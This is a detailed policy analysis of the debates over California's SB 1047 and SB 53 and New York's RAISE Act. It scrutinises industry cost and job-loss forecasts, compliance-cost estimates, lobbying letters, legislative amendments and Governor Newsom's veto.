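Most of the study describes the size of the industry. California had 32 of the 50 private AI companies that Forbes considered most promising, and in 2023 Bay Area AI startups raised $27.4 billion, or 52.6 percent of the world total. These figures show what the state would lose if every company left. Encina didn't estimate the share that would leave because of SB 1047, so the figures can't be used to forecast the bill's cost. California would lose $274 million a year if 1 percent of that funding went elsewhere and $13.7 billion if half did, and the study gives no evidence for which is more likely.

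Another problem is that the employment figures include workers outside AI. Encina counted 111,259 workers, with average pay of $215,968, in the government's industry category NAICS 541715, which it chose because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic fall under it. But the category covers research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology, so it also includes laboratories that work on crops, engines or new materials. Encina's estimate of $1.86 billion in state income tax is based on the same workers. CalChamber repeated the numbers as those of "just one AI-related sector" without giving the definition, so its readers could not tell that the numbers included other fields.

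Encina also reported, one after the other, that the Bay Area had 59 percent of national AI job postings and that all of California had 15.31 percent. These figures cannot measure the same thing. CalChamber quoted only the 59 percent.

Encina's argument that companies would leave is one page long. Its only source on startups is Andreessen Horowitz's June interview with Midha, which was part of the firm's campaign against the bill. Encina repeated Midha's questions about what counted towards the cost threshold, though the answers to some were already in the bill's text. The August amendments made another of his questions, about fine-tuning someone else's model, largely out of date. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) dates those amendments to the 19th and 22nd, soon after the study came out.

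For established companies, Encina cited 2023 research in which adding strings of gibberish to a prompt got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and other models. This is a fair reason to doubt that a developer could promise much about its model's safety, but it doesn't show that the developer would close. Moving to Texas wouldn't make the model any harder to trick.

Encina thought that other states would attract Californian companies because they already have technology centres and moving there costs less than moving abroad. But it was doubtful that moving would free a developer from SB 1047. Two of the US Chamber of Commerce's own staff, Crenshaw and Richards (2025), later wrote that businesses operating nationwide are "effectively bound by the most restrictive state laws" wherever they are based. If so, a developer that moved to Austin and kept its Californian customers would have paid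 for the move and still had to comply with SB 1047.

Encina also miscalculated the growth in California's revenue from capital gains taxes. It reported that revenue rose from $7.6 billion to $17.6 billion in ten years, "a 32% increase", but the increase is about 132 percent. The error understated the growth, so it hardly helped Encina's case, but it appears twice in the study and CalChamber copied it. The revenue figures also cover capital gains of every kind. Encina conceded that AI companies accounted for "just a portion" and didn't estimate its size.

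Other opponents made the same forecast with less supporting analysis. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a briefing from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, predicted that companies would leave California and take their tax revenue with them, but gave no estimate.

### How to cost a frontier bill

Analysts usually estimate the cost of a regulation by listing its duties, estimating the hours and outside fees each one takes, and multiplying by the number of companies covered. Will Rinehart of AEI describes a Californian example in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Economists working for the state estimated that a new privacy rule would take each business 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 at $56.40 an hour. The total was between $89 million and $354 million, depending on whether the rule applied to a quarter of the 52,326 businesses under the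 state's privacy law or to all of them. Rinehart kept the 120 hours but used the $148 an hour that outside consultants charge, which raised the cost per business to $17,760.

The cost of a law includes only the work that developers would not have done without it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study of how EU rules spread abroad, separates the cost of meeting a requirement from the cost of proving it, and points out that companies pay much of both only once. If a developer already tests whether its models can help people make biological weapons, a law requiring such tests adds little beyond the cost of documenting them. Senator Wiener's office relied on this reasoning when it described SB 53 as codifying commitments that developers had already made voluntarily. The same reasoning also lowers estimates of the bill's benefits, because a law that requires only what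 companies already do can change the behaviour only of those that lag behind or would later have stopped.

The example below assumes a developer that trains one $100 million model a year and does not yet do any of the required work. The hours come from Rinehart's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), for which he asked several chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. The lower rate, $100 an hour, is close to what California's economists used for lawyers, and the higher, $400, is close to the market rate Rinehart found for contract software engineers. The audit fee of $1 million is a guess.

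| Year and assumptions | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost of the work | Share of $100 million | Share with a $1 million audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, low | 1,070 | $100 | $107,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| First year, high | 2,810 | $400 | $1,124,000 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Later years, low | 280 | $100 | $28,000 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| Later years, high | 1,600 | $400 | $640,000 | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The hours are the weakest input because they are chatbots' guesses, not based on any company's records. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, apparently one of the chatbot answers that Rinehart used, allots 400 to 600 hours to writing the safety plan and carries a notice that nobody has verified it. Still, the guesses would have to be far too low for compliance to cost much relative to training. At $400 an hour, the work would have to take 25,000 hours, or about 12 people working full time for a year,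 to cost a tenth as much as the training run.

The costs omitted from the table may matter more. If a law delayed a release by a month and the developer's capital cost 10 percent a year, the delay would cost about $830,000 in financing, before any lost sales. In the worst case, SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models could have cost a developer the whole value of a model. This was the best economic argument available to the bill's opponents. Encina could have roughly estimated how often the ban would apply, but did not try.

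The calculation should also include benefits, which are harder to estimate than costs. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the incidents that the final law is meant to prevent include any that do more than $1 billion of damage. If compliance costs a developer $2 million a year, the law pays for itself once it lowers that developer's yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster by one in 500. For a $100 billion disaster, one in 50,000 would be enough. Nobody knows whether a published safety plan lowers the risk by either amount, but these thresholds give readers a specific probability to debate.

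### Figures from supporters and officials

Supporters tended to offer reassurance when a cost estimate would have helped. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, wrote in a passage Rinehart quotes that the act would "not require many changes" from what most AI companies were doing. This claim about companies' existing practices may well be right, but it doesn't include an estimate of the hours the remaining changes would take.

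Rinehart did estimate hours, but he read too much into the results. The wide spread between the chatbots' answers may only reflect differences between the chatbots, but he took it as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. In his earlier article he wrote that they "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials had, but several of his own results were lower. His RAISE Act figures are also out of date. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act copies its safety plan requirements from California's SB 53. A developer that complies in California can presumably reuse most of that work, so the New York law's extra cost should now be well below his range.

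The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimates what the bill would cost taxpayers but gives no figure for companies. It puts the justice department's expenses at $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and some consultants. Planning a public computing cluster would cost up to another $2.5 million. The estimates are based on the July text, under which the attorney general, not the state's emergency office, would have handled incident reports.

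The most relevant neutral estimate comes from the US Commerce Department, which proposed under President Biden that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. The department expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is 333 hours each for 15 companies, or between $33,000 and $133,000 at the rates in the table, and 1,000 hours each if there are only five. The estimate covers reporting alone, not safety plans or audits. Rinehart notes that three industry groups told the department it was far too low, and they may have been right. He also cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, who found that one federal paperwork estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

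### Colorado's 40,000 jobs

The largest job-loss figures in American debates over AI laws are for Colorado's SB 24-205, which did not concern frontier models. The law, enacted in 2024, aimed to prevent discrimination when businesses use AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing or health care. It put duties on the businesses that used such systems as well as on those that built them. *Unintended Costs* (Young, McKennie and Hereford, 2025), a report from the pro-business Common Sense Institute, estimated that the state would have about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 because of the law.

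Young and colleagues estimated the job losses by assuming that the law would raise production costs by 1 percent in finance, housing, health care, education, insurance and legal services. They entered that figure into REMI, a commercial model that traces how higher costs in one sector affect prices, investment and hiring elsewhere. They called the 1 percent "highly conservative", but also said they chose it partly because data were scarce. Under that assumption, a hospital with costs of $1 billion a year would spend $10 million a year complying with one AI law. When they calculated a cost from companies' actual spending on human resources technology, they got about $99 million for the whole state and 1,480 fewer jobs in 2030.

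Their estimate for AI developers depends even more on the assumption:

- If growth in venture investment fell by 17 percent, the smallest drop that an earlier study had found in Europe after the EU's data protection law, Colorado would have 328 fewer jobs in 2030.
- If it fell by 39.6 percent, the same study's figure for the drop in the average deal, there would be 764 fewer.
- If the technology sector's whole contribution to economic growth fell by about 40 percent, there would be 30,359 fewer.

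The European study covered venture deals, so it doesn't support assuming that an entire sector's growth would fall by the same proportion. Yet the report's summary of key findings gives only the 30,359 figure.

In the US Chamber's article, Crenshaw and Richards then extended the Colorado figures to the whole country. They calculated that similar rules nationwide could lead to the loss of 92,000 jobs by slowing small businesses' investment in AI, and up to 713,000 if productivity fell by 1 percent. They wrote that the Common Sense Institute "projects" this fall in productivity for Colorado, but the institute had not projected it. Young and colleagues had borrowed the 1 percent figure from the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that had put the cost of similar rules in that state at $38 billion. They described the figure as an assumption and showed what would follow if it came true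 in Colorado.

Even if the Colorado figures were sound, they would be little help in estimating what frontier bills would cost. They are large because the law covered hospitals, banks, landlords and schools, which New York's law does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use other developers' models, or build applications on them, have no duties under the New York law. A frontier law can still affect a hospital through prices, but the effect is tiny. If a developer with $500 million in revenue raised its prices 0.4 percent to cover $2 million of compliance costs, the total costs of a hospital that spends 1 percent of its budget on that developer's models would rise by 0.004 percent, which is 1/250 of what Young and colleagues assumed. Crenshaw and Richards nevertheless ended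 by grouping Colorado's law with proposals in California and New York.

The Colorado forecast cannot be checked against results, because the 2024 law will never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. After the repeal, *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026), an opinion piece in the Colorado Sun, repeated the estimate of 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion. It also cited a Colorado Chamber Foundation report that the law's passage had led companies to rethink investing in the state. That is possible, since companies can react to a law before it applies to them, but the model behind the forecast did not test this separate claim.

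### California since SB 53 took effect

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, which allows a limited test of the forecast that AI companies would leave California. Californian companies raised about $366 billion in venture capital between January and 20 August 2026, according to PitchBook data reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Fuel California’s Record-Setting Investment Surge* (2026). That was more than three times the total for the other 49 states and almost double the state's previous record, set in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic raised about half of the California total, but other Californian companies still raised more than the other 49 states combined.

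The state started from a strong position. Encina put the Bay Area's share of the world's AI funding at 52.6 percent for 2023, and TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) put it at about 60 percent for 2025. The investor Elad Gil's *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (2026) put the area's share of the value of private AI companies at 91 percent on 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect. At the start of 2026, San Francisco had its best quarter for net office leasing in nearly six years, mainly because of AI companies, according to *舊金山AI熱潮持續延燒* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

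Encina's warning about taxes looks half right, because the revenue hasn't left California, but the state would now suffer more if it did. In May 2026 the state's Legislative Analyst's Office reported a surge in revenue from AI-related companies. *California's AI revenue windfall masks structural deficits* (Webster, 2026) describes this surge as hiding a lasting gap in the budget. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) makes a similar point about the state's reliance on the proceeds of AI stocks.

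A few figures point the other way. *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reports that New York overtook the Bay Area in 2026 in the number of funds closed by new venture capital managers, for the first time in 20 years. *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted* (Carta, 2026) shows that Austin rose to third place nationally in pre-seed funding, the earliest money a startup raises. But San Diego, which is under the same state law as San Francisco, grew almost as fast. New fund managers and pre-seed startups are also very far from training frontier models, so SB 53 is an unlikely cause.

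None of this shows that Encina was wrong about SB 1047, which never took effect. SB 53 is a much lighter law and, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, omits even SB 1047's safety procedures before training. But it does keep a compute threshold, and Encina had argued that uncertainty over thresholds would be enough to unsettle startups. More than 4,000 Californian startups, not all of them in AI, raised money in the first eight months of 2026, which is evidence against that part of the argument.

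The boom also makes any effect of the law hard to see. Venture funding worldwide reached a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (Riley, 2026). If SB 53 had cost California $5 billion of investment, nobody could detect the loss in those totals. Funding data also don't reliably show where companies operate, because PitchBook can count a company as Californian while it hires in Texas. And a developer that dislikes the cost of the law may stay because leaving would not exempt it.

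A better test would compare where frontier developers and similar AI companies below the threshold hire, before and after January 2026. Even that test would be fragile, because so few developers are covered that one company's decision to open a large office in Seattle could reverse the result.

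## Letters from Congress and the AI companies, and the veto of SB 1047

On 7 August 2024, five days after Andreessen Horowitz answered Senator Wiener, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose wrote to Wiener and urged the legislature to put SB 1047 aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Her letter mattered more than another investor's would have because she belonged to Wiener's party and was the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles AI. Other members of Congress, AI companies, academics and trade groups later sent letters too.

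### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too young to write into law. She also wrote that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and largely ignored existing harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse, and that some companies would incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California. She supported the second prediction by citing Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe, which Andreessen Horowitz had also cited.

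Her best-supported point was about open-weight models. In July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had advised the government to monitor such models but not to restrict them for now. However, that advice was about the models of 2024, and Wiener's bill was mostly about later ones.

In his reply of 11 August, Wiener answered the complaint about neglected harms by saying that California usually considers AI bills one at a time, and he listed nine others then before the legislature. This was a fair answer. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists five of the nine as laws, including measures on election deepfakes and on labelling AI-generated content. It does not list AB 2930, the bill he cited on discrimination, so that part of Lofgren's complaint was still valid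 at the end of the session.

They also disagreed about the "kill switch". Lofgren wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Wiener answered that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession, and called the bill "clear" on this. Andreessen Horowitz had just pointed out that the July wording was less clear than that. Even so, Lofgren's prediction was weak, because a company that rents out a model through its own servers can cut off a customer with or without a law, and the bill was not meant to cover copies that customers had downloaded.

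### The claim about federal testing guidance

One of Lofgren's claims can be fully checked against the bill's text. She wrote that the bill required firms to "adhere to voluntary guidance" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards, and that this guidance "does not yet exist".

The first half is false. Under the 3 July text, the version in print when she wrote, a developer "shall consider applicable guidance" from NIST, a planned state agency called the Frontier Model Division, and other reputable standard-setting bodies. If NIST had recommended one way of testing whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a developer could have studied the recommendation, chosen another method that it thought better, and still complied with this clause. It would have broken the clause only by ignoring the guidance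 altogether. A court might still have asked why a company had rejected federal advice, so the guidance could have had some practical force, but the bill did not make it binding.

The second half is partly true. NIST had published a draft on managing the misuse of advanced models in July, which Wiener cited while acknowledging that the final version had not appeared. Some opponents of the bill also knew about NIST's work. A business coalition's letter of 23 August, hosted by the technology trade association CCIA (2024), cites the Commerce Department's July announcement of new AI guidance. But guidance from the Frontier Model Division did not exist, because the bill had yet to create the division. Anthropic (2024) had described this correctly two weeks before Lofgren wrote, when it objected that developers would have to "consider" what it called "yet-to-be-written guidance from state agencies".

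Lofgren could have made a better argument from another clause. The July bill required a safety plan to name particular tests and the results that would be enough to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. Researchers had not agreed on any such tests, so each developer would have had to pick its own and defend the choice. The bill created that difficulty, which would have remained even if NIST had published nothing.

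The inaccurate version spread anyway. On 9 August the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) repeated it, but worded it so poorly that it seemed to deny the existence of NIST itself, which was founded in 1901. According to Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, eight House Democrats repeated the claim on 15 August. But in a letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) said only that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were "significantly underdeveloped". That was a fair description of the field and did not depend on misreading the bill.

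### The House Democrats ask for a veto

In a letter of 15 August, Lofgren and seven other members of Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists her co-signers as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, did not sign but called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" in her own statement, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

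Part of the House Democrats' letter seems to come from open-source groups. On 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would make developers certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible to responsibly certify", and that developers could not control their users without harming rights such as privacy. A week later the House Democrats wrote that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights, including privacy (quoted in NetChoice, 2024). The wording and argument are so similar that the members' staff had very probably read the earlier letter. This passage echoes two nonprofits and a company that hosts open models, although Gandhi accused the members of echoing industry opponents of regulation.

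The members of Congress released their letter on the same day that the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved the bill with large amendments, so they had criticised a version that was about to be replaced. In a short response, which appears in Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, Wiener said he had revised the bill after feedback from industry, academia and the public sector, and that California had to act because Congress had not.

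Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, wrote the detailed rebuttal. He was right about the NIST claim, though he did not mention that the guidance on misuse was a draft. He was less fair in writing that the bill "simply" required developers to take reasonable care. That described the amended bill, but the members of Congress had been writing about an earlier version, which demanded "reasonable assurance".

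Lofgren and Eshoo took account of the changes in their letter of 19 August. They praised the new public reporting requirements but still wanted the Assembly to reject the bill, and said states should leave this subject to Congress. They also argued that California could not stop a developer in another state from publishing a model that Californians would download. This did limit what the bill could do about biological weapons, at least for developers with no business in California. Their suggestion that small firms needed a way to comply with the same requirements as large ones is harder to follow, since a firm that trained no covered model had no developer duties.

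Some of the dispute was about motives. Politico reported that Pelosi might oppose the bill because Wiener could one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that her position on the bill had nothing to do with elections.

### Anthropic bargains and OpenAI refuses

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they supported the bill's aim of making frontier models safe. Anthropic wrote on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, while the committee could still change the text. Anthropic's position was "support if amended". It promised to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes, but made no commitment if they made only some.

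Anthropic's main proposal was to replace most enforcement before any harm with liability after a catastrophe. Every developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan but could decide what went into it. Before a catastrophe, the state could act against a developer that failed to publish or carry out a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If weaknesses in the plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had misused the model.

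The company pointed out that its own plan was less than a year old and that it had found many ambiguities the first time it applied the plan to a product launch. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might choose the wrong safeguards and then force everyone to use them.

Under this approach, the threat of liability would be too small for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. A developer worth $5 billion whose model caused $100 billion of damage could cover at most a twentieth of it. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that sceptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "at their own peril", but a mass-casualty attack would mostly harm other people.

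OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, after the committee had amended the bill, and did not request any changes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks are matters of national security, that federal agencies have the expertise on them, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He mentioned three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. He said one would give the US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would fund AI education. Kwon was asking California to leave regulation to the federal government, but none of the three bills, as he described them, would require developers to test a model or write a safety plan.

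Wiener replied the same day that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of his bill, according to a copy of his press release on Longterm Wiki. That was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety plans, the attorney general's powers and the new Board of Frontier Models, but he objected to a state being in charge of them and did not call any of the duties unreasonable. Most of his stated objections would not have applied if Congress had passed the same text.

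Kwon also forecast that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, and quoted in support Lofgren's prediction that companies would incorporate elsewhere. He added that Pelosi and other members had urged a veto, although Pelosi had not signed the members' letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna in its letter to Newsom. The forecast gained prominent supporters but no evidence beyond Lofgren's example of Meta in Europe.

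Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote to Newsom on 21 August. He said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that he was not certain, and he did not ask the governor to sign it.

### What the August amendments changed

The Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill 11 to 3, and the Assembly adopted the new wording on 19 and 22 August, according to FastDemocracy. The table compares the letters' demands with the text the legislature passed.

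| Demand | Who made it | Final text | Evidence that the letter mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the penalty of perjury | Anthropic; Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked it | Removed | Weak for any one critic, since several objected |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic | Abolished; an existing agency took over its main tasks | Strong, since Anthropic had named the same agency |
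| Clarify or replace "reasonable assurance" | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face asked for a clearer definition; Anthropic proposed judging "reasonable care" | "Reasonable care", with four factors for courts to weigh | Mixed |
| Set a minimum cost for fine-tuning | Anthropic: $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | More than $10 million | Strong for the figure |
| End enforcement before harm, with narrow exceptions | Anthropic | Penalties require harm or imminent risk; injunctions do not | Strong, but Anthropic got only part of what it wanted |
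| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Anthropic | Kept | None; legislators refused |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Anthropic | 72 hours | None; legislators refused |

Several details of the changes to the bill matched itemised requests that Anthropic had made three weeks earlier. Government Technology, in an article from the San Francisco Chronicle, reported that Wiener had accepted a number of the company's suggestions, including the abolition of the new agency and the limits on lawsuits. This is better evidence of Anthropic's influence than the order of events alone, which would prove little because Wiener's office was talking to many critics at once.

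The same article traced the $10 million floor to worries from Garry Tan's side. Tan is Y Combinator's chief executive. Both accounts could be true if the investors raised the problem and Anthropic supplied the number. But legislators did not adopt Anthropic's whole formula. For somebody fine-tuning a model that had cost $500 million, it would have set the floor at $50 million, five times the floor in the final bill.

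The drafters seem to have brought back part of their own earlier text for the final bill's standard of care, whether or not Anthropic prompted them to. Anthropic asked in July for courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, and the final bill listed that among its four factors. Another factor was whether the plan was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of similar developers. A June version of the bill had already used those words in a list of points for model jury instructions, which legislators deleted on 3 July.

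The July text had allowed penalties for any violation, while the final text limited penalties against developers to violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk to public safety. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that a fine required "critical harms", but the text set a much lower threshold of any bodily harm or harm to property.

The bill let the attorney general seek penalties only after harm or when a threat was imminent, but that limit did not apply to injunctions. Government Technology was therefore also not quite right when it reported that the attorney general could sue only in those cases. The July text had allowed injunctions only where a model had done harm or posed an imminent risk, but the California Legislature removed that condition in August. Calvin explains that the drafters wanted to rely on California's ordinary rules,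 under which a court grants an injunction only against a threat of irreparable injury. A developer that had not written a safety plan could still have faced a lawsuit before any accident.

Some amendments made the bill stricter. Annual outside audits would have begun in 2026 instead of 2028, and developers would have had to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports. Anthropic had asked for public safety plans but not for earlier audits.

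### Letters asking Newsom to sign or veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. By then letters were arriving from people with very different interests.

| Letter | Date in 2024 | Signatories | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | 7 August | 4 professors | Support |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | 8 August | 3 organisations | Asked for major changes |
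| House Democrats | 15 August | 8 members of Congress | Veto |
| NetChoice and others | August, after the amendments | 8 organisations | Veto |
| Academics, founders and others | List updated 16 September | 228 entries | Veto |
| Current and former employees of AI companies | September | More than 100 | Sign |

The best-known supporters were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that it did not require a licence. In September, employees of companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind also asked Newsom to sign, so some OpenAI staff publicly disagreed with the company's position.

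Only nine signatories of the academics' *Open Letter* listed themselves as professors, including Ion Stoica of Berkeley and Yann LeCun of New York University, who also worked for Meta. Most of the others were founders, executives, investors and engineers, including three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its crypto arm. At least four names appear twice, so at most 224 people signed.

The letter offered few arguments, but some signatories added comments. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote that Nous had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. His comment was more concrete than the forecasts in the other letters. But Nous would have had a developer's duties only if it trained or fine-tuned models above the bill's thresholds, and those duties might still have applied after it left the state.

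NetChoice, a technology trade association, and seven other groups, including R Street and Chamber of Progress, argued that the law should punish misuse of models rather than regulate their development. This was a reasonable position, but they made two poor arguments for it. They cited research finding that language models cannot acquire new skills on their own, which has little bearing on whether a person could use a model to help build a weapon. They also warned that the phrase "average market prices of cloud compute" would leave developers "subject to regulatory whim". In the bill, that phrase came with the words "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so each company would have made the calculation first. They were right that CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, had shrunk to a plan with no guaranteed funding.

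On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies complained to Newsom of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability". Both phrases described the July version of the bill better than the version before him, whose main test for developers was whether they had taken reasonable care. The Chamber also objected to identity checks and shutdown requirements, which were still in the bill.

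### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, a day before his deadline. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) mainly argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Hardly any of the letters had made this argument. Opponents had mostly complained that the bill would reach too many companies, whereas Newsom's reasoning implied a broader law than Wiener's. Yet a year later he signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold, though the California Governor's Office (2025) notes that a state department must recommend updates to the law every year.

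Newsom's second reason was closer to the opponents' case. He wrote that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and that it "applies stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. NetChoice and several signatories of the academics' letter had also wanted the state to regulate uses of AI instead of models. Newsom's description is accurate in one sense, because a developer would have had to write a safety plan for a covered model even if it sold the model only for drafting emails. But it could mislead readers about who would bear the burden, because a shop that used the model to answer customers would have had no duties. The developer's duties concerned catastrophic harm. Wiener's bill regulated the model because the same model that drafts emails might also help somebody make a pathogen.

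Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence, as Lofgren did. She had written that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and he used the same eight words to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. His staff had probably read her letter, but the shared phrase does not prove that she changed his mind.

He did not repeat her false claim that developers would have to follow NIST's guidance. He wrote correctly that the institute was still developing guidance on national security risks, and cited this as an example of the expert work that should inform policy. He did not mention that the final bill required developers to consider the institute's guidance.

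Newsom agreed with Wiener about the role of the states. He wrote that California had a part in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He thus rejected OpenAI's main argument against the bill, although he vetoed it as OpenAI wanted. He also rejected NetChoice's view that the harms were too theoretical to regulate, writing that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe.

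In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open-source models, the shutdown requirement or companies leaving the state, which were among the most common objections to the bill. He did write that the bill might curtail innovation, and he opened with the statistic that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That is probably the Forbes figure that Encina had used in its study, but Forbes had ranked promising private companies, which excludes leading public companies such as Google and Microsoft.

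On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three experts, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, would help the state develop a replacement policy. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, nevertheless accepted compute thresholds as a first filter.

Lofgren welcomed the veto in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024). She repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level and said that Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, then asked the members who had sought the veto to pass the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, starting with whistleblower protection (MacKenzie,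 *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

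## SB 53: the second California bill and the letters about it

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, was at first much narrower than the one Newsom had vetoed. When Wiener introduced it in January 2025, it did little more than protect whistleblowers at AI companies and revive the plan for a public computing cluster. He added the transparency requirements in July, about three weeks after Newsom's experts published their report.

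### What the law requires

As signed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies on a safety plan that each large developer must write, publish and follow. The plan must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. The developer can change the plan at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

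SB 1047 would have judged developers by whether they took reasonable care, and SB 53 has no such standard. If a released model helped terrorists kill 1,000 people, the developer would owe no penalty under SB 53 as long as it had followed its plan, however weak, reported the incident on time and misled nobody. The victims' families could still sue under ordinary tort law, which SB 53 does not change.

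| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the safety plan | Reasonable care | Set by the developer |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No rule |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No rule |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but developers disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
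| Maximum first penalty for a $100 million model | $10 million | $1 million |

For a company whose revenue only just passes the $500 million threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own plans. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Founders had wanted this kind of protection in 2024, when they feared prison for honest mistakes in SB 1047's certificates.

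The whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, not to journalists. Within those limits the protection is fairly strong, because once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

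### How the expert report shaped the bill

The report that Newsom commissioned from Li, Chayes and Cuéllar came out in June 2025. It recommended principles and took no position on any bill. It favoured public disclosure by developers, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, and outside evaluation of models.

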